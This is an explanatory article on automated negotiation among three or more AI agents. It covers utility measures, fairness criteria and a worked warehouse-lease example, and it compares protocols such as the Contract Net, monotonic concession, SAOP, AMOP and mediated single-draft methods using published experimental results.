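# Automated negotiation among several AI agents: proposals, counter-proposals, acceptance and commitment

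## What a negotiation among several agents consists of

Automated negotiation is bargaining that computer programs carry out for people or organisations. The programs exchange offers under fixed rules until they agree on terms or the talks end without a deal. Computer scientists began studying it around 1980 as a way for networked machines to share out work. Large companies now let such programs settle some of their contracts with suppliers. Most of the theory and nearly all of the commercial use concerns two parties, typically a buyer and a seller. Negotiation among three or more parties over a single contract uses the same basic concepts but works differently in several respects.

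### Parties, deals and what a deal is worth

The program that negotiates is the *agent*, and the person or organisation it negotiates for is its *principal*. An agent may be a short list of hand-written rules or a language model like those behind chatbots. Either way, the principal hands over some decisions and keeps others. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a sale in which the seller may limit the discounts its agent can give or forbid it to use certain data, and the buyer may set its agent a spending cap or a minimum gain.

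In a negotiation each side can propose changes to the terms, so delegating a task to an agent does not by itself amount to negotiation. In November 2026 Amazon began to let companies give agents a budget on AWS Marketplace, its online shop for business software, along with rules about which purchases a person must approve. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) describes agents that search for, compare and buy software.

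The *issues* in a negotiation are the terms that can change, such as the site, rent and lease length of a warehouse. A *deal* fixes one value for every issue, so the number of possible deals grows quickly with the number of issues. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), language models negotiated over five issues with four options each, which makes 4⁵ = 1,024 possible deals.

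To compare deals an agent needs a *utility*, a number for how much its principal values each one. A common form, which Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, set out, is a weighted sum:

u(deal) = w₁·e₁ + w₂·e₂ + … + wₘ·eₘ

Here e₁ is the score of the value chosen for the first issue, w₁ is the weight of that issue, and the weights add up to 1. If a company gives the site a weight of 0.5, the rent 0.3 and the lease length 0.2, and a contract scores 80, 40 and 40 on them, its utility is 40 + 12 + 8 = 60. The formula is easy to compute, but it cannot represent cases where the value of one issue depends on another, such as a large loading dock that is worthless on a site lorries cannot reach.

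Utilities are normally private, and they are also estimates. Xie shows that two agents with the same fairness rule can fail to trade because each applies the rule to its own estimate of value. Suppose an item costs the seller 60, which both agents know. The seller's agent estimates that the item is worth 140 to the buyer, the buyer's agent estimates 100, and both have orders to split the gain equally. The seller's agent asks for 100, the buyer's agent will pay only 80, and they miss a sale that could have benefited both sides.

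A party's *walk-away value* is the utility it gets if there is no deal, and so the least it should accept. Researchers also call it the reservation value, or BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". A party's *surplus* is the utility a deal gives it above that value. A deal is *Pareto-efficient* when no other deal is better for one party and worse for none.

### Four warehouse contracts

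Three companies, A, B and C, want to rent a warehouse together. Their agents can choose one of four contracts, P, Q, R and S, which differ in site, rent and lease length. If they choose none, each company keeps its present storage, which it values at 45.

| Contract | Utility for A | Utility for B | Utility for C | Sum | Surpluses of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 40 | 30 | 160 | 45, −5, −15 |
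| Q | 60 | 65 | 50 | 175 | 15, 20, 5 |
| R | 35 | 80 | 55 | 170 | −10, 35, 10 |
| S | 50 | 48 | 85 | 183 | 5, 3, 40 |

P is A's favourite, but B and C would do better with no deal. R is B's favourite, but it leaves A ten points worse off than no deal. Only Q and S give every company more than 45 points, so only these two can get all three to agree.

Pareto efficiency does not help to choose between Q and S. All four contracts are efficient, because switching from any one to another makes at least one company worse off. Failing to agree is the only inefficient outcome, because Q and S both give every company more than the 45 points it gets without a deal. A and B prefer Q, while C prefers S. Moving from Q to S gains C 35 points but loses A 10 and B 17.

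One could choose the outcome with the largest sum of utilities, which is S with 183. The case for using the sum is strongest when the companies can pay each other. If each payment lowers the payer's utility by as much as it raises the recipient's, C can pay A 10 and B 17 to cover what they lose by accepting S instead of Q, and still have 58, compared with 50 under Q. Without such payments the case is weaker, since A and B get nothing from C's gain. The sum also depends on the units. Halving all of C's numbers changes nothing about what C wants, but it puts Q ahead of S by 150 to 140.5.

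The *product of surpluses* avoids this second problem. It is 15 × 20 × 5 = 1,500 for Q and 5 × 3 × 40 = 600 for S, and halving C's scale halves both products, so Q still scores higher. The measure is also called the Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash, who proposed it for two-person bargaining in 1950. A surplus near zero for any agent pulls the product down, as B's surplus of 3 does in S. The measure makes sense only for deals that everyone can accept. P has a product of 3,375, but only because the signs of its two negative surpluses cancel out.

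Nash derived the product from a few conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, including efficiency, equal treatment of parties in equal positions, and a result that does not depend on the units used to measure each party's surplus. His proof assumes that the parties can also agree on a lottery between deals. In the warehouse case, a lottery with a two-thirds chance of Q and a one-third chance of S would give expected surpluses of about 11.7, 14.3 and 16.7. Their product is about 2,790, well above that of either contract. Companies seldom choose premises by lottery, so with four fixed contracts the proof does not strictly apply, though the product can still be used to compare them.

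Other measures give different answers. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues list the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution alongside Nash's as a standard measure of fairness. It aims to give every party the same share of the most it could hope for. The most C can hope for from a deal that all three would accept is a surplus of 40, and Q gives it 5, or 12.5 per cent. Under S the worst-placed company is B, which gets 3 out of a possible 20, or 15 per cent. By this measure S is slightly fairer than Q. Anyone who builds or judges a negotiation system therefore has to say which measure counts, because the best deal may depend on it.

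### From proposal to commitment

A negotiation follows a *protocol*, a set of rules for who may send which message when, and what counts as agreement. Protocols differ, but most negotiations have four phases: proposal, counter-proposal, acceptance and commitment.

In the proposal phase, an agent proposes a deal. The proposal can be a *binding offer*, which the proposer must honour if the others accept it in time, or *cheap talk*, the game theorists' term for messages that carry no penalty and bind nobody. In the negotiations that Sarker and colleagues ran, every proposal and vote came with a public explanation, which was cheap talk because only the votes decided the outcome. Whether proposals bind matters a great deal, because an agent can use non-binding ones to learn about the others' positions. For example, C's agent could propose Q, see A and B accept at once, conclude that both have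 points to spare, and withdraw Q to press for S.

A first proposal can also exceed the agent's authority, leave open an issue that the parties will later quarrel about, or reveal too much. If A's agent reveals that A will take anything above 45, the others have no reason to offer more than S. Sometimes no acceptable deal exists, but no agent can tell because the walk-away values are private. MIT IDE's *How MIT students taught AI agents to trade* describes a marketplace that checks for this in advance. A matching algorithm compares what sellers and buyers have posted on price, quantity, timing, location and quality, and opens a negotiation only where the two overlap. The check is reliable only if the companies post accurate figures.

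An agent that rejects an offer makes a counter-proposal, and at some point it usually makes a *concession*, a move to an offer that is worse for its own side. With three parties, concessions can lead to a very uneven deal. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues consider an agent that concedes whenever at least one of the others has made as many new offers as it has. If two such agents negotiate with a third that never concedes, each of the two keeps conceding in response to the other's concessions. In the warehouse case, A's agent would start at P and B's at R, both would move to Q, and both would end at S while C's agent kept repeating S. C would have a surplus of 40, and A and B would have 5 and 3.

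The opposite policy, conceding only when every other agent has kept pace, can stall the talks. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues show three agents stuck in a loop. Two repeat old offers because the third has fallen behind, and the third keeps accepting one of those offers instead of making a new one. The researchers fix this by counting an acceptance as a concession. In *Anthropic's Project Deal* (2026), a commentary on an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, Artificial Lawyer similarly warns that someone will have to teach deal-making agents when to stop. A deadline or a limit on rounds ends any loop, though not necessarily with a deal.

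To decide whether to accept an offer, an agent compares it with its walk-away value and with what it might still get by waiting. An agent can lose a good deal by waiting too long or take a bad one by accepting too eagerly, and language models make the second mistake more often than one might expect. Sarker and colleagues gave each of five parties private scores and a private walk-away value. When GPT-5.4-Mini answered without reasoning first, it reached agreement in 99.5 per cent of games, but the rate of invalid agreements, in which a party accepted less than its own walk-away value, was 67.8 per cent. When the model reasoned first, it reached agreement in 95.5 per cent of games, and the invalid rate fell to 14.7 per cent. A test that counted only agreements would therefore have ranked the model higher without reasoning, even though it negotiated worse. GPT-5.4-Mini is a small model and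 stronger ones may do better, but comparing an offer with a walk-away value is simple arithmetic, and a few lines of ordinary code outside the model could enforce it.

Commitment is the step that turns acceptance into an obligation. In research set-ups, acceptance and commitment often happen together because the first accepted deal ends the game, but in business they are often separate. Revilla and Saenz (2025) report in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* that Walmart's system negotiates replenishment terms for cheap, frequently bought goods without human approval, while at the shipping company Maersk a human expert approves the final agreement. An acceptance by Maersk's agent is therefore provisional, and a supplier who treats it as final risks having the deal rejected.

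An agent may also have accepted something it had no authority to accept, or the parties may hold different versions of the text. Revilla and Saenz stress that when an AI tool makes a mistake, the company is responsible, not the software. Negotiations among three parties carry a further risk, because the parties rarely sign at the same instant. If A and B sign Q and give notice on their old storage, and C then pulls out, A and B are worse off than if they had never negotiated.

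### Why three parties are harder than two

When two parties negotiate, a deal passes only if both accept it. Three or more parties can choose between a *unanimity rule*, under which every party must accept, and a *majority rule*, under which a stated number, fewer than all, must accept. A majority rule stops one party from blocking the rest, but it can leave the group without any stable choice.

Suppose the three companies vote on the contracts in pairs. B and C prefer R to Q, A and C prefer S to R, and A and B prefer Q to S, so each of these three contracts loses to another by two votes to one. P loses to all three. The majority therefore has no consistent ranking of Q, R and S, even though each company does. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

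The order of the votes decides the outcome. If Q meets R first and the winner meets S, the group chooses S. If R meets S first, the group chooses Q. If Q meets S first, the group chooses R, which gives A 35, compared with 45 if there were no deal. A's principal can therefore lose by taking part even if its agent makes no mistakes. When agents negotiate under majority rule, control over the agenda may matter more than bargaining skill.

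Alliances are unstable for the same reason. Suppose B and C agree to support R. A's agent then offers C its support for S, which raises C from 55 to 85, and C leaves B. B's agent now offers A its support for Q, which raises A from 50 to 60 and leaves C out. C can then win B back by offering to support R again. Any alliance is open to a better offer from the party outside it unless its two members can bind themselves to each other.

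Requiring unanimity stops the circling, because the group cannot leave Q without the consent of A and B, who would lose by it. But it also gives each party a veto, and some vetoes are stronger than others. If the talks broke down with Q on the table, A would lose 15 points and B 20, but C would lose only 5, so C can more easily stall in the hope of S. A party that wants the talks to fail can simply keep saying no. Sarker and colleagues required only four votes out of five in their five-party games, in which one party secretly preferred no agreement. The other four could then pass a deal without that party if they all agreed, but the same rule would let four parties impose a deal on an honest fifth.

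### From the Contract Net to language models

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes the first well-known protocol for negotiation between machines. In a network of computers, a machine with a task to hand out announces it, others bid, and the announcer awards the contract. Smith's example was a network of sensors that maps road traffic. Machines with processing power but no sensors looked for sensors well spread over their area, while each sensor looked for the nearest machine that could process its data. Smith required that a negotiation have no central control, that information flow both ways, that each party judge the information from its own point of view, and that agreement come from both sides choosing each other. These requirements still describe the field well. But Smith's machines were solving one problem together and had no conflict of interest, so the protocol had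 little need for walk-away values or defences against false bids.

Later work dropped the assumption of a common goal. In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, researchers enter programs that bargain for themselves with private utilities, and from 2015 to 2018 each negotiation had three agents. These programs usually communicate only by choosing among deals on a fixed list. Language models have brought back ordinary language, and with it persuasion, bluffing and misunderstanding. Test environments have grown accordingly. *AgenticPay* (2026) covers settings from one buyer and one seller to markets where many buyers and sellers negotiate over several products.

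Commercial use, by contrast, has come through purchasing departments. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as running AI negotiators on a large scale, with binding terms. PYMNTS is a trade publication, but Revilla and Saenz, who have studied human–AI collaboration for more than six years, describe systems at the same three companies. Their account is more useful because it distinguishes the degrees of autonomy: full at Walmart for certain goods, partial at Vodafone, and subject to a person's approval at Maersk. Other companies are at an earlier stage. In CPOstrategy's *How Ahold Delhaize USA and Pactum are bringing agentic AI* (2026), a director at the American grocery group Ahold Delhaize USA describes a pilot with selected suppliers.

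In all these cases a company's agent faces a supplier, and the supplier need not have an agent. Deals with agents on both sides are newer. In November 2026, a cross-border deal between one agent from Russia and one from India was announced at the Russian conference AI Journey. Осипов (2026), in *AI Journey. ИИ-агенты впервые заключили сделку*, reported it as the country's first. That deal also had only two parties, and the evidence on how three or more agents bargain over one contract comes almost entirely from competitions and laboratory games.

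## Choosing the rules of the negotiation

Someone has to choose the protocol before any agent can make an offer. The protocol sets whose turn it is, and *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* also includes the kinds of deals that agents may make. People often settle one issue at a time, but that makes it harder to trade one issue against another. If the three companies in the warehouse case fix the site first, none of them can later give way on it in return for a lower rent. All the protocols below therefore use complete offers, which cover every issue.

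### The Contract Net: one party chooses

The Contract Net suits situations where one party has a task to assign and several others could do it. Smith gave its messages a fixed form. The machine with the task, which he called the manager, sends an announcement with four parts: who may bid, a short description of the task, the information a bid must contain, and an expiry time. In his traffic-mapping example, machine 25 invited bids only from machines with sensors in its own area and asked each for its position and a list of its sensors. Machine 42 replied with its position and three sensors, and machine 25 awarded it the task and specified which two to use. A machine that wins a task can split it up and announce the parts, becoming a manager itself.

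The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body for agent software, later turned this into a standard. In the version that FIPA (2002) published, the messages run as follows:

```
initiator to all:      call for proposals (task, conditions, reply-by time)
each participant:      propose (price, date, ...) or refuse
  -- reply-by time passes --
initiator to bidders:  accept-proposal or reject-proposal
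accepted bidders:      inform (done, or the result) or failure
```

Without a reply-by time, the initiator could wait forever for a participant that never answers. Smith thought late bids were harmless, since ignoring them means at worst choosing a less suitable contractor. Under FIPA's stricter rule, the initiator automatically rejects late bids.

A bid commits the bidder to do the task if the initiator accepts, which is risky for a bidder that has answered several calls at once. The initiator, by contrast, may accept one bid, several or none. In an iterated version of the protocol, it can also answer a batch of bids with a new call. JADE's *ContractNetInitiator*, a ready-made component for building agents in Java, supports this with a single command.

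The Contract Net does not help three companies that must sign the same lease. Suppose A's agent, as initiator, asks the others to propose a contract. B bids R and C bids S. A would choose S, which is worth 50 to it, while R is worth 35 and no deal is worth 45. But the award creates an agreement between A and C only. B never offered S and has no commitment to anyone. The companies could use the Contract Net later to collect bids from landlords or removal firms.

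### Monotonic concession, and the trouble with a third party

The *monotonic concession protocol* is a set of rules for bargaining in which two sides start far apart and move towards each other. As Endriss (2006) describes it in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, two agents make proposals at the same time in each round. After the first round, each agent either repeats its last proposal or replaces it with one that is better for the other agent. They reach a deal when either agent values the other's current proposal at least as much as its own. The talks fail if both agents repeat their proposals in the same round.

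These rules work well with two agents. The talks must end, because the number of possible deals is finite and every move raises the value of the offer to the other side. Each agent can also check that the other is obeying the rules, because it only needs to know what the new offer is worth to itself.

With three agents, it is unclear what counts as a concession, since a new offer can be better for one opponent and worse for the other. Endriss lists seven possible definitions and examines whether, under each, the talks must end, some agent can always concede until they agree, and the other agents can detect a false concession.

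| A new proposal counts as a concession if ... | Talks must end | Someone can always concede | Others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| it is better for every other agent (strong) | yes | no | yes |
| it is better for one and worse for none (Pareto) | yes | no | if they report their gains |
| it is better for at least one (weak) | no | yes | if they report their gains |
| the others' utilities have a higher sum (utilitarian) | yes | yes | no |
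| the worst-off of the others gains (egalitarian) | yes | no | no |
| the others' utilities have a higher product (Nash) | yes | only if all utilities are above zero | no |
| it is worse for the proposer (egocentric) | yes | yes | no |

No definition has all three properties, which matters in the warehouse example. Suppose the agents open with compromises, with A proposing S, B proposing Q and C proposing R. Under the strong and Pareto definitions, no agent then has a valid move, because every move would leave one of the other agents worse off. If A moves from S to Q, B gains and C loses. If B moves from Q to S, C gains and A loses. If C moves from R to Q, A gains and B loses.

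The weak definition lets them move, but B's agent can then switch between Q and R forever, because going from Q to R helps C, going back helps A, and each step counts as a concession. The utilitarian definition does better. It allows C to move from R to Q, since this raises the combined utility of A and B from 115 to 125. The move ends the talks because A values Q more than its own proposal, S. But C's agent needs to know A's and B's utilities to see that the move is legal, and neither A nor B can verify this alone.

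If the utilities were public, the agents could use a simpler method, which Endriss also describes. Each agent submits one proposal, and the proposal with the highest product of utilities wins. When each agent's utility is its surplus, an agent does best to propose the deal it likes most among those with the highest product. In the warehouse case, all three agents would propose Q, and the negotiation would end in one step.

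Deciding who should concede next is no easier. Under the economist Frederik Zeuthen's well-known rule for two agents, each agent works out what fraction of its own proposal's value it would lose by accepting the other's, and the agent with the smaller loss concedes. Endriss tries extending the rule to three agents by having each consider the proposal that is worst for itself. In his example, one agent proposes a deal worth 10 to itself and 9 to each of the others, while each of the others proposes a deal worth 10 to itself, 8 to the first agent and 5 to the remaining one. Under this rule, the first agent must concede, although its proposal is the obvious compromise and no concession it can make would help.

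### Taking turns: the Stacked Alternating Offers Protocol

Many designers let agents offer what they like and set rules only for when each agent may act. Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues (2017) define two such protocols in *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*. Both extend the ordinary two-party exchange of offers to more than two agents and require every agent to agree for a deal.

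In the *Stacked Alternating Offers Protocol* (SAOP), agents take turns in a fixed order, and all of them see every move. On its turn, an agent can accept the latest offer, replace it with a new one, or walk away, which ends the negotiation for everyone.

```
repeat until the deadline:
    the next agent in the fixed order does one of these:
        new offer:  the offer replaces the last one; acceptances = 1
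        accept:     acceptances = acceptances + 1
        walk away:  stop, no deal
    if acceptances = number of agents: the current offer is the deal
```

The count starts at 1 because the rules treat an agent as accepting its own offer. The first agent cannot accept on the first turn because there is no offer yet.

Here is how the warehouse talks might go, with A first, then B, then C:

1. A offers P.
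2. B offers R, which also rejects P.
3. C offers S.
4. A offers Q.
5. B accepts Q.
6. C accepts Q, and the three have a deal.

On the sixth turn, C's agent could offer S again instead. If A and B accepted, C would get 85 rather than 50, and A and B would each still do slightly better than with no deal. Whether C should try this depends on how much time is left.

The deadline can decide the outcome. An offer needs two further turns to collect the other two acceptances, so the last offer that can succeed comes on the third-to-last turn. Suppose everyone knows the talks stop after turn 12. Turn 10 belongs to A, who offers Q, and the others accept because they would otherwise get 45. If the limit is 11 turns, the last useful offer comes on turn 9, which belongs to C, who offers S. A and B accept for the same reason, and C gets 35 points more than under the 12-turn limit.

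A time limit makes this harder to exploit, because the agents cannot be sure which turn will be the last. The 2015 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition used SAOP with a three-minute limit. The order of turns still matters. In *Evaluating Multiparty Multilateral Turn-Taking Negotiation Protocols*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Festen (2018) points out that the first agent can steer the talks and the last has more information when it acts. Festen accepted both biases to keep the protocol simple. An organiser can reduce them by drawing the order at random, or by reversing it in a second negotiation when the same parties meet often.

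### Bidding first and voting afterwards

SAOP leaves some opinions unheard. In the example above, C never says what it thinks of P, because B replaces P before C's turn. The *Alternating Multiple Offers Protocol* (AMOP) avoids this by splitting each round into bids and votes:

```
repeat until the deadline:
    each agent in turn puts one offer on the table
    for each offer on the table:
        every agent votes accept or reject
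        if all accept: that offer is the deal, stop
```

No agent can walk away, although one that wants to leave can reject everything until time runs out.

Suppose the warehouse agents use AMOP and vote for any contract worth more than 45 to them. In the first round A bids P, B bids R and C bids S. B and C reject P, A rejects R, and all three accept S. C gets its favourite contract, although A and B both prefer Q, because nobody bid Q. If A had opened with Q, the agents would have voted on Q first and passed it. Under AMOP, an agent that opens with a bid the others cannot accept lets an agent with a more modest bid win.

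More patient agents would reject S in the first round. A and B would then both bid Q and vote against S, while C would bid S again and vote against Q. Every agent would know how the others had voted on both offers, which SAOP does not guarantee, but they would still have to decide who gives way.

The extra information takes time to collect. With three agents, a round of AMOP uses twelve messages (three bids and nine votes) to make three offers, while twelve messages in SAOP can carry up to twelve offers. *Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains* (2016) describes a compromise for two agents, in which one can make several offers in a turn and the other can accept any of them without a separate vote.

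### What happened when researchers compared them

Aydoğan and colleagues tested both protocols on Genius, a software platform for negotiating agents. In each negotiation, three agents had three minutes to agree on a deal. There were ten scenarios, each with between 216 and 2,304 possible deals. Five were cooperative, with many deals that suited everyone, and five were competitive. The researchers ran every scenario ten times in each of the six possible orders of agents, for a total of 600 negotiations per protocol. All the agents used the same simple strategy of lowering their demands as time ran out.

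SAOP did better than AMOP in all ten scenarios. Utilities ran from 0 to 1, so the highest possible sum for three agents was 3. In the cooperative scenarios, the sum averaged 2.67 under SAOP and 2.43 under AMOP, and the product of utilities, which the researchers used to measure fairness, averaged 0.71 and 0.55. The gaps were smaller in the competitive scenarios, where the sum averaged 2.04 under SAOP and 1.91 under AMOP, and the product averaged 0.32 and 0.26.

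The likely reason is speed. In three minutes the agents completed about 15,000 rounds of SAOP but only 3,000 of AMOP. Because they lowered their demands as time passed, agents using AMOP tried fewer deals at each level of demand and may have missed good ones. Limiting rounds instead of minutes would have separated the protocol's quality from its speed, but the researchers left that test for later.

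Festen's thesis repeated the comparison with better agents and a harder problem, and got the opposite result. He calls AMOP "AMCP", for Alternating Multi-offer Consensus Protocol. Three of the strongest agents from the 2015 competition negotiated over 655,360 possible deals in which the value of one issue depended on others. With every combination of agents and roles, he ran 999 negotiations under each protocol, again allowing three minutes per negotiation.

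All of them ended in agreement. Festen then measured how far each deal fell short of the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the best possible result for the worst-off agent, so lower numbers are better:

| Shortfall from ... | SAOP | AMOP |
|---|---|---|
| the Nash solution | 0.1179 | 0.1154 |
| the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 0.2177 | 0.2117 |
| the best result for the worst-off agent | 0.2052 | 0.2034 |

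Festen writes that the agents "prefer" the more complex protocol, AMOP, but this means only that they scored slightly better under it. They made 43 offers a second under AMOP, compared with 141 under SAOP, and still reached deals about as good after an average of 762 offers instead of 2,006. The differences in outcome are tiny, and the statistics behind them are shaky. Festen reports an average absolute gap of 0.0030 between matched pairs of negotiations on the Kalai–Smorodinsky measure, but the two protocols' averages differ by 0.0060, and the average absolute gap cannot be smaller than the difference between the averages. However, the competitors had written these agents for SAOP, which should have put AMOP at a disadvantage.

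The two studies suggest that SAOP is the safer choice for fast, simple programs with little time, and that the choice matters much less for stronger programs. Neither provides much evidence about language models, which may need several seconds for a message and so have time for dozens of offers instead of thousands. With so few rounds, the votes in AMOP may be worth the time they take.

### A mediator and a single draft

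Both protocols assume that agents can find good offers. That is hard when a contract has many clauses whose values depend on each other. Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, studied contracts with 100 clauses that could each be included or left out, giving about 10³⁰ possible contracts. The value of each clause to an agent depended on which others were included.

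Their solution borrows from human diplomacy. A mediator keeps one draft, proposes changes and asks the parties only whether they accept:

```
base = a random contract
repeat a fixed number of times:
    draft = base with one random clause put in or taken out
    every agent votes accept or reject on the draft
    if all accept: base = draft
base is the final contract
```

The simplest voter is a *hill-climber*, which accepts a draft only if it prefers the draft to the current base. Two hill-climbers get stuck after a few improvements, because almost any single change would then leave one of them worse off. Their final contracts reached 86 per cent of the highest possible sum of utilities.

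The researchers therefore tried *annealers*, which accept a change for the worse with probability e^(−ΔU/T), where ΔU is the loss and T is a "temperature" that falls during the talks. A loss of 5 has a 61 per cent chance of acceptance when T is 10 and less than a 1 per cent chance when T is 1. Accepting small losses early lets the draft move from a mediocre contract towards a better one. Two annealers reached 98 per cent of the highest possible sum.

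But an annealer does badly against a hill-climber. The table shows what each agent got, as a share of the best it could have had:

| | Agent 2 is a hill-climber | Agent 2 is an annealer |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 is a hill-climber** | 0.73 and 0.74 | 0.99 and 0.51 |
| **Agent 1 is an annealer** | 0.51 and 0.99 | 0.84 and 0.84 |

The hill-climber vetoes every change that hurts it, while the annealer accepts many changes that make it worse off, so the draft moves towards the hill-climber's ideal contract. Each agent does better as a hill-climber whatever the other does, yet two hill-climbers both do worse than two annealers. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of sensible individual choices that leave everyone worse off.

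Two remedies failed. Starting an annealer at a lower temperature protects it, but the results are then little better than with two hill-climbers. An annealer can also watch how often the other agent accepts and switch to hill-climbing if necessary, but this takes several hundred proposals, and the agents have settled 40 to 60 per cent of the final value by the hundredth.

Moving the risk-taking from the agents to the mediator worked. The agents vote as hill-climbers but mark each vote as strong or weak. In *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts*, Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003) score a strong accept as 1, a weak accept as 0, a weak reject as −1 and a strong reject as −2. The mediator adopts any draft whose total is zero or more, so one agent's strong accept is enough to offset another's weak reject. Early in the talks it also adopts some drafts with negative totals. This method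 reached about 99 per cent of the highest possible sum of the agents' utilities.

The scoring gave agents a new reason to exaggerate, since an agent that marked all its votes as strong got 0.93 against an honest agent's 0.66. To prevent this, the mediator counts how often each agent has overridden the other and never lets the difference exceed three. With this limit, an agent that exaggerates wastes its overrides on changes it hardly cares about, and honest voters do better.

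Without these refinements, the mediator does not help. Klein and colleagues found that ordinary concession without a mediator reached 94 per cent of the optimum on complex contracts, compared with 86 per cent for a mediator with two hill-climbers, though the 94 per cent result apparently used 40 clauses rather than 100. Where only a few contracts are possible, a single draft also gives the mediator a lot of power. If the warehouse mediator drafts S first, all three accept it, and Q then fails because C would lose 35 points. If it drafts Q first, S fails because A and B would lose.

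Klein and colleagues ran their experiments with two agents but note that any number can vote. *Nonlinear Negotiation Approaches for Complex-Network Optimization* (2019) uses the same method for several parties in a problem modelled on choosing Wi-Fi channels. All of this requires a mediator that everyone trusts. *Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains* points out that there may be no obvious candidate in places such as shopping malls, where customers come and go among competing vendors.

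### Unanimity or majority

SAOP, AMOP and the basic single-draft method all require unanimity. Dropping that requirement takes one line of code, but it changes the negotiation more than any other choice here. Bargaining theory predicts quite different shares when unanimity isn't required, and unanimity favors an agent that has limited what it can accept before the talks begin.

Festen mentions a variant of AMOP in which a majority can pass a provisional deal, after which the agents keep talking until everyone agrees or time runs out. This would work badly in the warehouse case, even though the majority deal is a safety net and the group can still look for something better. B and C would pass R in the first round, which leaves A with 35. B's walk-away value would then be 80, more than it would get from any other contract, so it would refuse everything else and the continued talks could not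 help A.

There are options between giving every party a veto and giving none. Kaptein's *A Survey on Multilateral Negotiation Models with Alternating Offers Protocol* describes a model in which each issue has its own list of groups that can settle it. The warehouse companies could let any two of them decide the lease length but require all three to agree on the site. The survey also describes protocols in which a party satisfied with its share can leave with a partial agreement while the others continue. That works for dividing money, but less well for a building that needs three tenants to pay the rent.

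Unanimity is the better default when a deal binds everyone and could leave a party worse off than no deal, as R does for A. A majority rule makes more sense when the stakes are small and the same parties decide together often, so that losses even out, or when one party is likely to block everything. Under a majority rule, a party that could lose badly should have the right to opt out before the deal takes effect.

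### Who sees what, and when the talks stop

In SAOP and AMOP every agent sees every move. This prevents misunderstandings, but it also helps agents that adapt to others' moves. In AMOP the agents vote one after another, so the last voter on an offer knows whether its vote will decide the outcome. Festen suggests that all agents write their offers privately, reveal them together, vote on all of them at once and only then see the votes. This is easy to do in software and has few drawbacks.

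Private talks raise a different problem. If A's agent negotiates with B and then separately with C, the result with B changes what A can fall back on with C. Kaptein describes research on a producer that deals with two retailers in this way, in which the order of the talks was part of the producer's strategy. The party in the middle also learns things that the others do not. Private channels make sense when a company is buying from competing suppliers who should not see each other's prices, but open negotiation is safer for parties that must sign one contract together.

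Every protocol needs a deadline. *A Survey on Bilateral Multi-Round Cloud-SLA Negotiation Strategies* (2025), which covers negotiations over cloud-computing contracts, finds that two protocols dominate the research, and both have one. The designer also has to specify what happens when time runs out. In SAOP and AMOP the negotiation ends without a deal, which puts pressure on every agent with a low walk-away value. In single-draft mediation the last draft that everyone accepted becomes the contract, so delay does less harm, and an agent that already likes that draft can reject every later one until time runs out. Each move should also have a time limit. Endriss suggests treating an agent that misses it as one that has refused to concede.

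### Free conversation or typed messages

People rarely negotiate in fixed turns. Dave de Jonge and Carles Sierra modeled their Unstructured Communication Protocol on human negotiation, so any agent can make or withdraw an offer at any time. Agents accept an offer by repeating it, and they have a deal when all of them have proposed the same thing. Aydoğan and colleagues point out that this is difficult for programs because an agent cannot tell whether a silent opponent is thinking, waiting or gone.

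Language models can handle open conversation, but it is not always clear what they have agreed to. If C's agent writes "Q could work for us if the rent came down a little", another agent may read that as an acceptance, a rejection or a new offer. With *typed messages*, an agent must label each move, for example as a proposal, an acceptance, a rejection or a piece of information, and a program outside the model counts only the labelled moves. Such labels are older than language models. One of the two protocols that dominate cloud-contract research gives every offer one of four states, and ACCEPTABLE means that a party would take the offer as it stands.

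Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MASBench*, measured how much such structure helps. In one of their tasks, five agents with private calendars had to find a 20-minute slot that suited everyone. The researchers tried free conversation, then added a structured memory of which slots the agents had suggested and rejected, and finally added a protocol in which agents narrow down the options, propose slots and vote on them. The table shows how often the group found a valid slot in 200 tasks:

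| Model | Free conversation | With memory | With memory and protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 1% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 17% | 36.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 22.5% | 38% | 63% |
| Qwen-Plus | 13.5% | 40% | 63.5% |

Compared with memory alone, the protocol roughly halved the text that Gemini's agents exchanged but increased GPT-5-nano's by two thirds. Two general-purpose frameworks for running teams of language models, CAMEL and AgentVerse, succeeded in 7 to 40 per cent of a subset of the tasks, compared with 42 to 67 per cent for the researchers' own structured version.

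These agents all wanted a meeting, so the results do not show that typed messages lead to fairer or better deals among rivals. None of the four models is among the strongest of 2026, and stronger ones may need less help, but the gains are large and the method requires few resources.

The five-party games of Sarker and colleagues, also from 2026, separate talk from votes in the same way for agents with conflicting interests. Agents can still use language, for example to explain why a term matters, but a friendly sentence does not commit them to anything. Each vote should name the exact contract it refers to, preferably by an identifier, so that two agents cannot accept different versions.

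### Which rules suit which situation

The recommendations below follow from the evidence above, which is strongest for fast programs and weakest for language models with conflicting interests.

| Situation | Suitable rules | Main thing to watch |
|---|---|---|
| One party hands out a task that several others could do | Contract Net, with a reply-by time | Bids bind the bidders but not the initiator |
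| Two parties, with private utilities | Alternating offers or monotonic concession | Someone must decide what happens if both stand firm |
| Three or more equal parties, fast programs, little time | SAOP with a time limit and a random order | The last agent able to make a useful offer has an advantage |
| Three or more equal parties, slow agents, few rounds | AMOP with simultaneous votes | The first acceptable offer to reach a vote wins |
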